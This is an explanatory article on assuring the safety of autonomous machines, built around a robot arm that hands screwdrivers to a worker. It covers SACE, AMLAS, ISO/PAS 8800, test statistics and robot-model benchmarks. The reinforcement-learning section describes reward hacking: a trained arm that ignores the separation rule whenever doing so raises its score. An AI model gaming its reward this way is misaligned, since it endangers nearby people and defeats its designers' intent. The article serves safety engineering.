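Engineers first state which tasks the machine will do by itself. A robot that delivers packages around an office, for instance, might rely on a person to load and unload it. The robot arm in this example takes a screwdriver from a rack, carries it to the worker and lets go once she has hold of it, but somebody else refills the rack.

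Engineers then define the operating domain by listing every feature of the surroundings that could affect safety. Choosing the right level of detail is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues note that "door" is too vague for the office robot, because some sensors cannot detect translucent material, so the engineers must also specify what the doors are made of. Similarly, the definition for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area must list adults and children separately. But if engineers add too much detail, they get more combinations than they can analyse.

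For the arm, they might specify one trained adult at the bench, with or without gloves, in normal indoor light, and screwdrivers up to a stated length. They also have to consider people and things that play no part in the task, such as a cleaner who reaches under the bench or a colleague who leans over it.

Within this domain, the engineers describe operating scenarios, each a series of scenes linked by actions and events. A scene is a snapshot, such as the arm holding a screwdriver while the worker tightens a bolt. In the scenario used here, the arm is carrying a screwdriver towards the worker's left side when she reaches across the bench for a box of washers. If neither changes course, her forearm will cross the arm's path.

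### Decisions that are dangerous even with perfect perception

The engineers next divide the scenario into steps and mark the points where the arm needs information or has to make a decision. "Is any part of the worker about to cross the planned path?" is a yes-or-no question about the world. If the answer is yes, the arm has to decide what to do. Hawkins and colleagues also count doing nothing as a decision. An automatic insulin pump can seriously harm a patient if it leaves the dose unchanged while the patient's blood sugar rises.

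In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) developed decision safety analysis, a method for examining these choices, from existing safety techniques. In the version that SACE uses, engineers list the options at each decision point, then work out what would happen if the machine took each one, both when it has the facts right and when it has them wrong. McDermid and colleagues describe the purpose as finding decisions that would be undesirable even if the machine had a perfect model of the world; a better camera would not prevent such decisions.

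Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a mobile robot that has an object in its path. It can carry on at the same speed, slow down, change its path, or stop. The tool-handing arm has the same four options, with these outcomes when the worker's forearm is about to cross its path:

| Option | The arm has detected her forearm | The arm has missed her forearm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Hits her | Hits her |
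| Continue more slowly | Hits her less hard, or passes after she has moved | Hits her less hard, or passes after she has moved |
| Take another path | Safe only if the new path is clear and the blade points away from her | Has no reason to choose this |
| Stop and hold the screwdriver | Usually safe, though she may run into the arm or the blade | Might stop for another reason and get in her way |

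The middle column tests the decision alone, because the arm's information is correct. The York example rates changing path as "safe", but Hawkins and colleagues define that option as a change that preserves the necessary separation. The software that plans the arm's movements has to find such a path and may find a bad one. Engineers should therefore split the option into several. For example, one detour might keep the blade pointing away from the worker, while a shorter one might turn the robot's wrist so that the blade points straight at her.

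The specification also needs to cover false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that is hit from behind after stopping at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there. A robot arm that stops because it wrongly detects a worker's forearm will mostly just waste the worker's time.

From the table, the engineers can write hazardous scenarios. Each one combines what the machine is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. Two of them are:

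- The arm is carrying a screwdriver to the worker, her forearm is about to cross its path, and the arm continues at the same speed.
- The arm is carrying a screwdriver to the worker, her forearm is about to cross its path, and the arm takes a detour that turns the blade towards her.

Neither description mentions what the arm has detected. Hawkins and colleagues leave this out on purpose, because a false picture of the world is only one possible cause of a dangerous decision. The arm might continue at the same speed because its camera missed the forearm, or because its software gives too much weight to finishing on time. The dangerous detour could happen without any error of perception, because the software looks for the shortest path that keeps the arm a certain distance from her body and nobody specified that the direction of the blade matters.

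Osborne and colleagues call their method a first step, and they demonstrate it on a single real-world example. The example shows that engineers can derive requirements this way, but not how many dangerous decisions they would miss.

### From hazardous scenarios to requirements

The next product of SACE is a safe operating concept, which sets out how the machine must behave to keep the hazardous scenarios under control. To write it, engineers need a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE does not supply. There is no agreed definition for self-driving cars. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the British Law Commission asked for views in a report on whether such a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority.

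The main part of the concept is a set of requirements for the whole machine. Hawkins and colleagues recommend fixed sentence patterns, in which "while" introduces a state, "when" introduces an event and "shall" introduces the response. The two hazardous scenarios might lead to these requirements:

- **Crossing paths:** while the arm is carrying a screwdriver outside the handover zone, when any part of the worker is about to cross its path, the arm shall leave that path or begin to stop before the gap between them falls below 0.8 metres.
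- **Direction of the blade:** while the arm is carrying a screwdriver, the arm shall keep the blade pointing away from the worker.

Engineers calculate the distance in the first requirement much as they do for a guided vehicle. Suppose the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, its safety system responds in 0.1 seconds and its brakes take another 0.2 seconds to stop it. At the standard speed of 2 metres per second for hands and arms, the worker's hand covers 0.6 metres in those 0.3 seconds. The arm covers 0.05 metres before the brakes act and, at an average of half its speed, another 0.05 metres while braking. Adding 0.1 metres for errors in measuring their positions gives 0.8 metres. The engineers must measure this distance from the tip of the screwdriver, not from the gripper.

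All these figures are assumptions until somebody checks them. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about the distance a self-driving car keeps from the vehicle in front, which depends on how hard both can brake and how slippery the road is. Engineers must validate such assumptions and record them in the safety case.

The requirement applies only outside the handover zone because an arm that always kept 0.8 metres away could never hand anything over. Inside the zone, the engineers need other requirements, such as limits on how fast the arm may move and how hard it may push. A fenced robot does not have this problem because its job never requires it to touch anyone.

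The second requirement is necessary even if the robot arm always meets the first. A robot arm that stops in time may still be holding a blade in front of her forearm as it moves at 2 metres per second. Hitting the motionless gripper might bruise her, but the blade could go into her arm. If no detour keeps the blade pointing away from her, the robot arm has to stop before it turns its wrist.

A requirement written in a fixed sentence pattern can still be ambiguous. "Pointing away" could mean that the blade merely misses the worker or that it points in the opposite direction. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that each project keep a dictionary of such terms. For this one, the engineers might require an angle of at least 90 degrees between the blade and a line from its tip to the nearest part of her body. They would then have to check that the arm can still reach the handover zone.

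The safe operating concept may also include a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which the machine can be used after a fault. For example, a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed. Engineers can also restrict the machine's tasks. If the camera above the bench fails, the arm could keep tidying the rack but stop handing out tools.

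Engineers then divide the requirements for the whole machine among its parts. McDermid and colleagues distinguish requirements for understanding from those for deciding. To deal with crossing paths, the arm's perception software must locate a forearm, gloved or bare, quickly enough for the safety system to respond within 0.1 seconds. Its planning software must reject any path that would bring the arm too close. If either part learns its behaviour from data, engineers switch to a companion method called AMLAS for that part.

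As with conventional software, the detailed requirements must preserve the intent of the original one at every level. Hawkins and colleagues warn that this is often harder for autonomous systems because the semantic gaps can be large. For instance, the original requirement covered "any part of the worker", but the detailed requirement to locate "a forearm, gloved or bare" does not cover her head if she leans forward and puts it in the way.

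In the remaining stages, engineers justify the design, deal with failures it could introduce, show that the machine stays safe outside its operating domain, and verify the result.

There is little evidence yet of how well SACE works in practice. McDermid and colleagues reported in 2024 that engineers had more experience with AMLAS than with SACE, and admitted that their approach was not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. Fuller case studies were still only planned in the July 2026 edition of the SACE guidance. So far, SACE is useful because it makes engineers write down choices they might otherwise leave to a programmer, such as whether the direction of a blade matters.

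### Is the list of scenarios complete?

The procedure depends on the list of scenarios, because engineers write requirements only for dangers they have identified. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can produce a complete list for a complex, open environment such as a city street. Engineers can only try to keep the number of missing scenarios small.

The work grows quickly as features are added. Whether the worker's forearm will cross the path has two possible answers in reality and two in the arm's model, which makes four combinations. With four options for each combination, a full table has 16 rows. Every further yes-or-no feature, such as whether a second person is nearby, multiplies the number of rows by four. A single decision has 4⁵ × 4 = 4,096 rows with five features and more than four million with ten. Engineers can merge many of these rows and rule out others as impossible,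 but each merger or exclusion is a judgement that could be wrong.

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The most troublesome are the unknown hazardous scenarios, and further analysis of the known features does not necessarily reveal them.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest having people with different kinds of experience review the list, using simulations to help them picture each scenario, and comparing the list with data from machines in operation. However, the reviewers may all overlook the same thing, and a simulator contains only what somebody programmed into it. Operational data is the best way to find scenarios nobody anticipated, but engineers who rely on it will learn of some dangers only after the machine has encountered them.

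Such data can at least give a rough idea of how much is missing. Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to work out, for example, what share of the animals in a habitat belong to species not yet recorded there. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a factory has recorded 10,000 handovers, and 30 kinds of situation occurred only once, the estimate is 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. An arm that makes 500 handovers a day would meet a new kind of situation about three times every two days.

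The estimate does not show whether the new situations will be dangerous, and it assumes that the factory will operate much as before. It also depends on how the engineers sort their records. If the log has only one category for people, a child who wanders up to the bench on a family open day will not count as a new situation.

### Causal models of the environment

In 2026, Burton and other researchers proposed using causal models of the environment to search for scenarios more systematically. In a causal model, engineers record what influences what, instead of listing situations one by one. Near the end of a shift, for example, the worker may hurry, which makes her more likely to reach across before the arm has finished moving. In winter, the end of the shift may also be when low sun shines through a window and makes the camera more likely to miss her hand. With the model, engineers can see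 that the hurrying and the glare tend to occur together, which they might miss if they listed the two separately.

Engineers can also use such a model to predict the effect of a change, such as moving the bench away from the window. They can defend leaving a feature out of the analysis if they can show that it influences nothing relevant to safety. With only a plain list, they could not defend the omission, because the list does not show why anything is missing.

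The unsolved difficulty is the size of the model. To describe 20 yes-or-no features completely without knowing how they influence one another, engineers would need a probability for every combination but one, or 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. A causal model in which no feature has more than three direct causes needs at most 2³ = 8 probabilities per feature, or 160 in total.

The saving disappears if a feature has many direct influences. With 20, it needs 2²⁰ probabilities, unless engineers can justify a simpler rule for how the influences combine. How a person moves around a busy workshop may well depend on that many things, and the engineers have to support every probability with data or expert judgement. They can shrink the model by leaving out weak influences, but they then have to show that these are also weak in the rare situations that cause accidents.

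Even a model of manageable size contains only what somebody thought to include. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better calibration, adjusting a model's probabilities to match what really happens, cannot recover a hazard that the model has no way to represent. The paper is about models that machines use while operating, but this point applies equally to models that engineers use beforehand. If nobody included loose sleeves in the model of the bench, no amount of data about gloves, sunlight and working hours will reveal that a sleeve could catch on the screwdriver.

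## What changes when the decision rule is learned from data?

To keep the robot arm at the assembly bench away from the worker, its software has to find her forearm in a camera image. Nobody can write a satisfactory rule for this, because a forearm may be bare, gloved, half hidden behind a box or blurred by movement. Engineers instead collect thousands of images, mark the forearms in them, and use them to train a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. A training program adjusts the network's numerical settings, or parameters, until its outputs mostly match the marks. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) describes the change as replacing a detailed software specification with representative data sets.

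### Why reading and covering the code reveal so little

If an engineer had written a rule that stops the arm whenever a laser scanner measures anything closer than 0.8 metres, an inspector could find that rule in the code, trace it to its requirement and check the number. A neural network's ability to detect gloved forearms depends on very many parameters, none of them specific to gloves. The inspector can confirm that the program does its arithmetic correctly, but this does not show whether it will detect the worker.

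Code coverage also becomes much less informative. A typical network performs the same operations on every image, so a single photograph of an empty bench could run every statement in the program. The team could report full coverage without having tested the network on an image of a forearm.

Engineers can also conclude less about untested cases when the rule is learned. If the laser rule works at 0.79 and 0.81 metres, they can be fairly sure about all other distances, because the rule changes at only one point. They can't generalise this way about a network, because slight changes in the image can change its output. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions attacks that fool a network by altering one pixel. When a network fails a test, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers usually have to retrain it and then repeat the tests it had already passed.

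Rueß and Burton say traditional safety engineering relies on a responsible person to fall back on, behaviour regular enough to test, well-defined surroundings, and a complete specification before operation. They argue that none of this holds for AI systems. That is slightly overstated for a detector whose parameters no longer change, since it will normally give the same output for the same image, although a camera above a busy bench hardly ever records the same image twice.

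A network fails to generalise to new images if it does well on its training data but badly on other examples from the environment it was meant for. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that scores lower than expected in testing. Its developers examine the errors, find that images with bright sunlight fail more often than others, and collect more of them.

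A network lacks robustness if a small change to an input it can handle makes it fail. The guidance mentions a cancer classifier that must tolerate chest X-rays rotated by up to 15 degrees. The classifier would lack robustness if it found a tumour in an upright image but missed the same tumour when the image was turned five degrees. Developers can train against this weakness by adding copies of each X-ray rotated in one-degree steps, but only if they have thought of rotation as a possible problem.

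### How AMLAS builds a safety case

AMLAS is the University of York's method for assembling evidence about a learned component. In each of its six stages, engineers do the technical work and write part of the safety case. McDermid and colleagues regard such methods as a supplement to existing safety processes, not a replacement.

In the first stage, engineers decide which of the whole machine's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. Their choice depends on the machine's other parts. If a laser scanner also detects people near the arm, the engineers may need less evidence about the camera's network than if it worked alone.

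The second stage turns those requirements into measurable targets. In the guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. This requirement becomes a performance target, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 or placing a feature within five pixels of its true position, and robustness targets, such as working in all expected lighting and for people in any pose. A single overall score is not enough, because some errors are more dangerous than others. A car may kill somebody if it reads a 40 mph sign as 70, but will only annoy the drivers behind it if it reads the sign as 30.

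Performance targets for a learned model should follow from the risk to the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives the example of software that must recognise a certain sign while an aircraft taxis. The paper uses a fault tree for the aircraft to derive a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the average probability of missing the sign, or one miss in 5,000 taxi operations. This limit applies after further software has confirmed the detection, so it cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 0.93 on single camera frames.

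The third stage of AMLAS requires engineers to specify four properties of the data. The last column of this table applies them to the arm.

| Property | Example from the guidance | Possible requirement for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the data match the conditions of use | Road images taken from the height of the car's own camera | Images from the same type of camera, at its height above the bench |
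| Completeness: the data cover the range of conditions | Images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and under street lamps | Bare, sleeved and gloved forearms in the light of every shift |
| Accuracy: the labels are right | A pedestrian's position marked at the point nearest the road | Outlines that include gloves and loose sleeves |
| Balance: no important group is too rare | Enough women in the data for a model of kidney failure | Enough images of workers reaching with the left hand |

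Google DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure had impressive results, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, so the results were much weaker evidence of how well it worked for women. Labels can also be flawed, even when experts supply them. In a study of retinal scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced labels decided by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had agreed on through discussion.

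Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. For software that sorts road signs into 43 classes, the guidance lists seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, not counting dirt on the lens or graffiti on the sign. Engineers can check their data against these combinations to find what is missing, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They then have to collect examples or explain why the gap does not matter.

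In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate networks, record why they made each choice, and compare the candidates on data they kept out of training. In the fifth, a separate team verifies the chosen network with data the developers have never seen. This team tries to make the network fail, and looks for realistic combinations that are rare in ordinary data, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. The team must keep its data secret because developers who saw an image that caused a failure could add it to the training data, and the network might then handle that image correctly while still failing on others like it.

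In the sixth stage, engineers install the network in the machine, test the two together and keep a log of wrong outputs. A network that finds forearms perfectly on a powerful office computer might run too slowly on the robot's computer.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows that a team can complete the AMLAS process, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence. It presents a safety case for a learned component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS concentrates on development and requires a lot of manual work, which may become unmanageable for a vehicle with many learned components. A more basic limit is that Hawkins and colleagues take the acceptable level of risk as an input, and they admit that good data cannot guarantee a network that meets its requirements. AMLAS makes it easier to see where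 the evidence is weak, but someone still has to decide whether it is enough.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. They use it with ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 mainly adds a safety life cycle for AI. As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it, engineers begin with a safety argument and requirements for the AI system, then manage the data and develop the model. They derive the requirements from several sources, including a definition of the possible inputs and any weaknesses they discover in operation. The safety argument continues through the system's whole life, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025).

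Not every component needs all three documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) studies a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The paper uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. It also criticises the document for assuming that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says no one has done this for cars that drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over. Nolte and colleagues similarly complain that the document requires a traceable link between the vehicle's safety and the AI's performance but gives no specific method for making one. This is a large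 omission, because a performance target of 98% is of little use if the team cannot justify choosing it over 99.9%.

ISO/PAS 8800 fits the newest models least well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers large language models in vehicles and finds the existing solutions incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which is whether a model behaves as people want it to. The paper also treats slow responses as a hazard, since a model that takes too long to answer could delay steering.

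### A good score with doubtful evidence behind it

Even when engineers have a target, a test score above it may not show that they have met it. Burton and colleagues, who proposed causal models of the environment in 2026, give the example of a detector that must be right at least 98% of the time and passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests (99.5%).

Chance alone could hardly explain such a result. The standard error of the score is

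√(0.995 × 0.005 / 40,000) ≈ 0.00035,

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.43% to 99.57%. Its lower end is well above the target.

The calculation assumes that the labels are right and that the test images resemble what the detector will encounter in use. When people checked 1,000 of the labels, they found three wrong. At that rate, about 120 of the 40,000 tests have a wrong label, and the detector may have passed some of them only because its answer matched the wrong label. Even if all 120 were wrongly recorded as passes, the detector would still have passed 39,680 tests, or 99.2%, which is above 98%.

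Doubt about whether the images are representative is more damaging. Including both doubts lowers the estimate to 98.76% and puts the lower bound below the target. The detector and its test results are unchanged, but the engineers can no longer claim with confidence that the detector meets the requirement.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) developed the method behind this example. They use subjective logic, an extension of probability in which an opinion has separate shares for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Subjective logic distinguishes a coin that someone has tossed a thousand times from one that nobody has tossed, whereas an ordinary probability of heads could be 50% for both.

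One way to arrive at 98.76% is to give the test evidence a weight of 98.5% and treat the remaining 1.5% as a coin toss:

0.985 × 0.995 + 0.015 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9876.

An uncertainty of 1.5% is as much as would remain after about 131 perfectly trustworthy tests, because in the usual form of subjective logic *n* tests leave an uncertainty of 2 / (*n* + 2). With so few tests, nobody could rule out a true success rate below 98%. Running another million tests on similar images would not help, because the same doubt would apply to them. The engineers would do better to check more labels, or to compare the test images with a few weeks of recordings from the place where the detector will work.

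Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* describes a similar case, in which a detector finds 98% of the objects it should. A cautious estimate of that rate is 96%, which falls to about 95% when the researchers account for what they know about the model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The figure of 98.76% is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because it depends partly on a judgement about how far to trust a set of images. Another team could reasonably choose a different weight, but ignoring the doubt amounts to choosing a weight of 100%, which is harder to defend.

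### Robots that learn by trial and reward

Engineers may train the arm's planning software by reinforcement learning, because people cannot mark the correct movement for every instant of a handover the way they can mark the forearm in a photograph. The robot tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapted AMLAS to this kind of training.

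The robot needs an enormous number of attempts, and many of the early ones go badly. An untrained arm holding a screwdriver could injure a worker beside it, so engineers do most of the training in simulation. The simulator then takes the place of the data, and Imrie and colleagues apply the same four properties to it. It must reproduce the real physics accurately, cover the surroundings completely, and supply inputs like those from the robot's own sensors. The training plan must also be balanced, returning the robot to situations that need practice.

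The worker is probably the hardest thing to simulate. Engineers can measure how quickly the arm stops and enter the figure, but they also need to reproduce how she reaches, hesitates, drops things and turns back for them, and how she reacts to the robot. If the simulated worker always pulls her hand away when the arm approaches, the arm never hits her and so never loses reward for pushing ahead. It could finish training without a collision and then hit a real worker who is looking at the bench and doesn't pull away.

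The reward can be wrong even if the simulation is right. Suppose the arm earns 10 points for delivering a screwdriver, loses 1 for every second it moves, and loses 2 if it comes within 0.8 metres of the worker outside the handover zone. The direct path takes two seconds and breaks the distance rule, so it earns 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 points. A detour that keeps the distance takes five seconds and earns 10 − 5 = 5. A well-trained arm will therefore take the direct path every time. It will ignore the separation requirement whenever doing so raises its score, which engineers call reward hacking.

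A penalty of 4 would make the detour the better choice in this example, but a much larger penalty may not. If the penalty is 50 and the worker has a one-in-five chance of stepping too close during the detour, the average result is 10 − 5 − 10 = −5 points, so the arm does better by staying at the rack and earning nothing.

Engineers can instead count violations separately and limit their expected total. But that total is an average, so a robot can stay below the limit and still come dangerously close a few times. The verification team therefore needs to record the distance itself rather than rely on the reward. Imrie and colleagues mention another possible surprise, a delivery vehicle that earns a high reward but always drives in reverse, which might endanger its cargo.

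The paper's reward formula has a sign error. It subtracts a penalty that is already printed as a negative number, so a programmer who copied the formula literally would reward the vehicle for collisions. The text makes clear that collisions are meant to reduce the reward.

Imrie and colleagues tested a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers tested it from random starting positions. A verification team did the same, then ran more trials with the vehicle starting 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

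| | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random starts | Verifiers, 500 random starts | Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both random tests but missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. The shortfall in reaching the goal could be chance, since the standard error with 250 trials is about three points. The time spent in unsafe zones is stronger evidence of a problem, because it rose by half. The passes are also less reassuring than they look, because the requirement limits the vehicle to 20 steps in an unsafe zone, while the test results are averages. An average of 16 could include many missions that broke the limit. The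 example also assumes that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and Imrie and colleagues leave the move to a physical robot for future work.

### From camera to motor in a single model

In the arm described so far, one component finds the forearm and another plans the path, so engineers can set targets for each. An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into steering or motor commands. Versions for robots often take a written instruction too, and researchers call these vision-language-action models. Many of them build on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge, general collections of text and images.

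*DriveSafer* (2026) argues that such models show promise over separate modules and hand-written rules for driving in rare situations and in complicated scenes with many road users, partly because they can draw on data from the whole internet. This is a serious advantage in an open environment. For example, a model whose training data included costumes may handle a man in a dinosaur costume better than rules that don't cover them.

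The same paper's main argument against relying on these systems yet is that strong average performance can hide rare, catastrophic failures. These systems also give engineers fewer places to look for evidence. Without a separate detector, engineers have no output to compare with a five-pixel target, so they have to judge the behaviour of the whole machine. In Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle, the learned controller had complete control, so its requirements were the same as the vehicle's.

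Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten versions of robot models on simulated tasks such as picking up a can of soup. They changed one kind of condition at a time, for example by moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Arm started in another pose | Different background |
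|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 67.7 |

A factory that chose a robot by its score under unchanged conditions could easily choose badly. Seven of the ten models beat π₀-fast on that score, but none of them performed better than it when the camera was moved, as will eventually happen by accident in a workshop.

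Fei and colleagues found that the robot models they tested had learned which movement went with which scene. The models appeared to cope fairly well with reworded instructions, but on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task. This is a reason to doubt whether telling such a robot to keep away from someone's hand would make much difference.

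Newer models do better, but the weakness remains. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and, without further training, in 80.03% of 10,030 altered versions from LIBERO-Plus. The best of the ten earlier models averaged about 73% across the seven kinds of change, but the new model still failed about 2,000 of the altered tasks. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), one model's success rate fell by 36.5 percentage points when the robot started in a different state. The paper also gives results for an older model, π₀.₅, under four other kinds of change. It succeeded in about 96% of attempts under two of them, and in 20.8% and 0.75% under the others, so its average of 53.3% is far from its success rate under any of the four.

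*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) increased the size of the changes in three steps. As the camera moved further, the success rate of the robot model GR00T N1.7 fell from 63% to 46% and then 29%. Errors in the reported position of the arm's tip had a larger effect, with success rates of 59.5%, 33.5% and 16.5%. But the success rate rose from 72% to 81.5% as the researchers added more irrelevant objects, so engineers can't assume that a more cluttered table is always a harder test.

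All these figures measure whether the robot completed its task, not whether it was safe. They count an arm that hits someone while delivering the soup as a success and one that drops it harmlessly as a failure. *SafeStage* (2026) tests safety by running four robot models in simulation and checking for danger before, during and after each task. It compares an ordinary instruction with ones that mention safety in general or spell out the precaution needed.

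Studies of driving models face the same problem of familiar tests. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unfamiliar route in a simulator with a similar familiar one to measure how much worse a model performs when the route is unfamiliar. *AutoAgent0* (2026) found that three end-to-end driving models collided more often on unfamiliar routes. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two other end-to-end models in 100 scenarios, 75 with roadworks, 10 with people crossing where they shouldn't, and 15 with pedestrians or other vulnerable road users hidden from view. It reports clear safety concerns and examines cases where a model could see what mattered but still acted unsafely. Handling unfamiliar situations is the reason for preferring end-to-end models, so these results weaken the case for them. The results do not show that hand-written rules would have done better, since none of the three studies is mainly a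 comparison with rules.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested three large models that interpret images on clips of robots. The models had to judge whether the robot was safely separated from people and objects, already touching something, or about to. Their best score was 56%, on a measure that counts both missed dangers and false alarms and gives each category equal weight. A human expert reached 74% on the same clips, so some of them must have been hard for anyone to judge. The models were worse at judging contact between the robot and its surroundings than the risk to a person, and Wang found the same kinds of failure in real recordings.

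## How much testing would show that an autonomous system is safe?

Engineers who cannot predict a machine's behaviour from its design can still run it and count the accidents. They first need a target accident rate, because the length of the test depends on how rare accidents must be. ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, calls this target an acceptance criterion.

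### Safe enough compared with what?

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists several principles from which engineers may derive the criterion. One is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until any further one would be unfeasible or cost far too much for its benefit. This suits a milling machine, whose makers know what a better guard would cost and what it would prevent. But the principle gives no number to test against, and a machine could satisfy it and still be too dangerous if nobody has found a practicable way to make it safer.

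Another principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as the present one. It is easy to apply when new signals replace old ones on the same railway. When software replaces drivers, somebody has to decide whether the present system includes drunk drivers and cars too old to have modern safety features. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from an American research organisation, warns that such a standard may give manufacturers a reason to make cars only as safe as required.

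A third principle, positive risk balance, is that the machine should reduce harm overall. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), Germany's ethics committee on automated driving made this a condition for approving such vehicles. But an overall figure does not show who bears the risk. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. Automated cars cut the total to 60, but 30 of those killed are now pedestrians. Deaths have fallen by 40% overall but risen by 50% among pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in the cars.

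The RAND commentary also considers a looser standard, under which cars go on sale slightly less safe than human drivers and improve with experience. This might save more lives in the long run, but the people killed in the early years would not benefit, and a public backlash could stop the industry. Burton, writing for the York programme, wants a structured argument that the car follows safe driving principles in all foreseeable circumstances, as far as is reasonably practicable. He would not make any statistic the overall goal, but the argument would still include claims about how often things go wrong, and those claims need evidence.

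An example in ISO 21448 shows how engineers turn a principle into a number. Automatic emergency brakes sometimes activate needlessly, and another car may then hit the vehicle from behind. In the example, needless braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate the average distance between these collisions by dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year, and they may add a safety factor. As Betschinske and colleagues point out, the criterion is strict in one respect, because needless braking does not always lead to a collision. But it also ignores the rear-end collisions that the brake cannot prevent, which makes it more lenient.

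### Three divided by the target rate

Let *p* be the probability of an accident in one kilometre. If every kilometre carries the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). Engineers want a car that just fails the target to have little chance of passing the test, so they choose a distance that such a car would complete without an accident only 5% of the time:

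e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

Driving this distance without an accident shows, with 95% confidence, that the car's accident rate is below *p*. For example, if the target is one collision in 3.85 million kilometres, the car has to drive about 11.5 million kilometres without a collision.

The formula works for any unit of exposure, such as hours or handovers. If a factory will accept one injury in a million handovers from the robot arm that passes screwdrivers, the arm has to complete three million without an injury. At 500 handovers a day, that takes more than 16 years. A hundred identical arms could do it in two months.

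Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, applied the same reasoning to cars. They used American accident rates for 2013, which give these distances at 95% confidence:

| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

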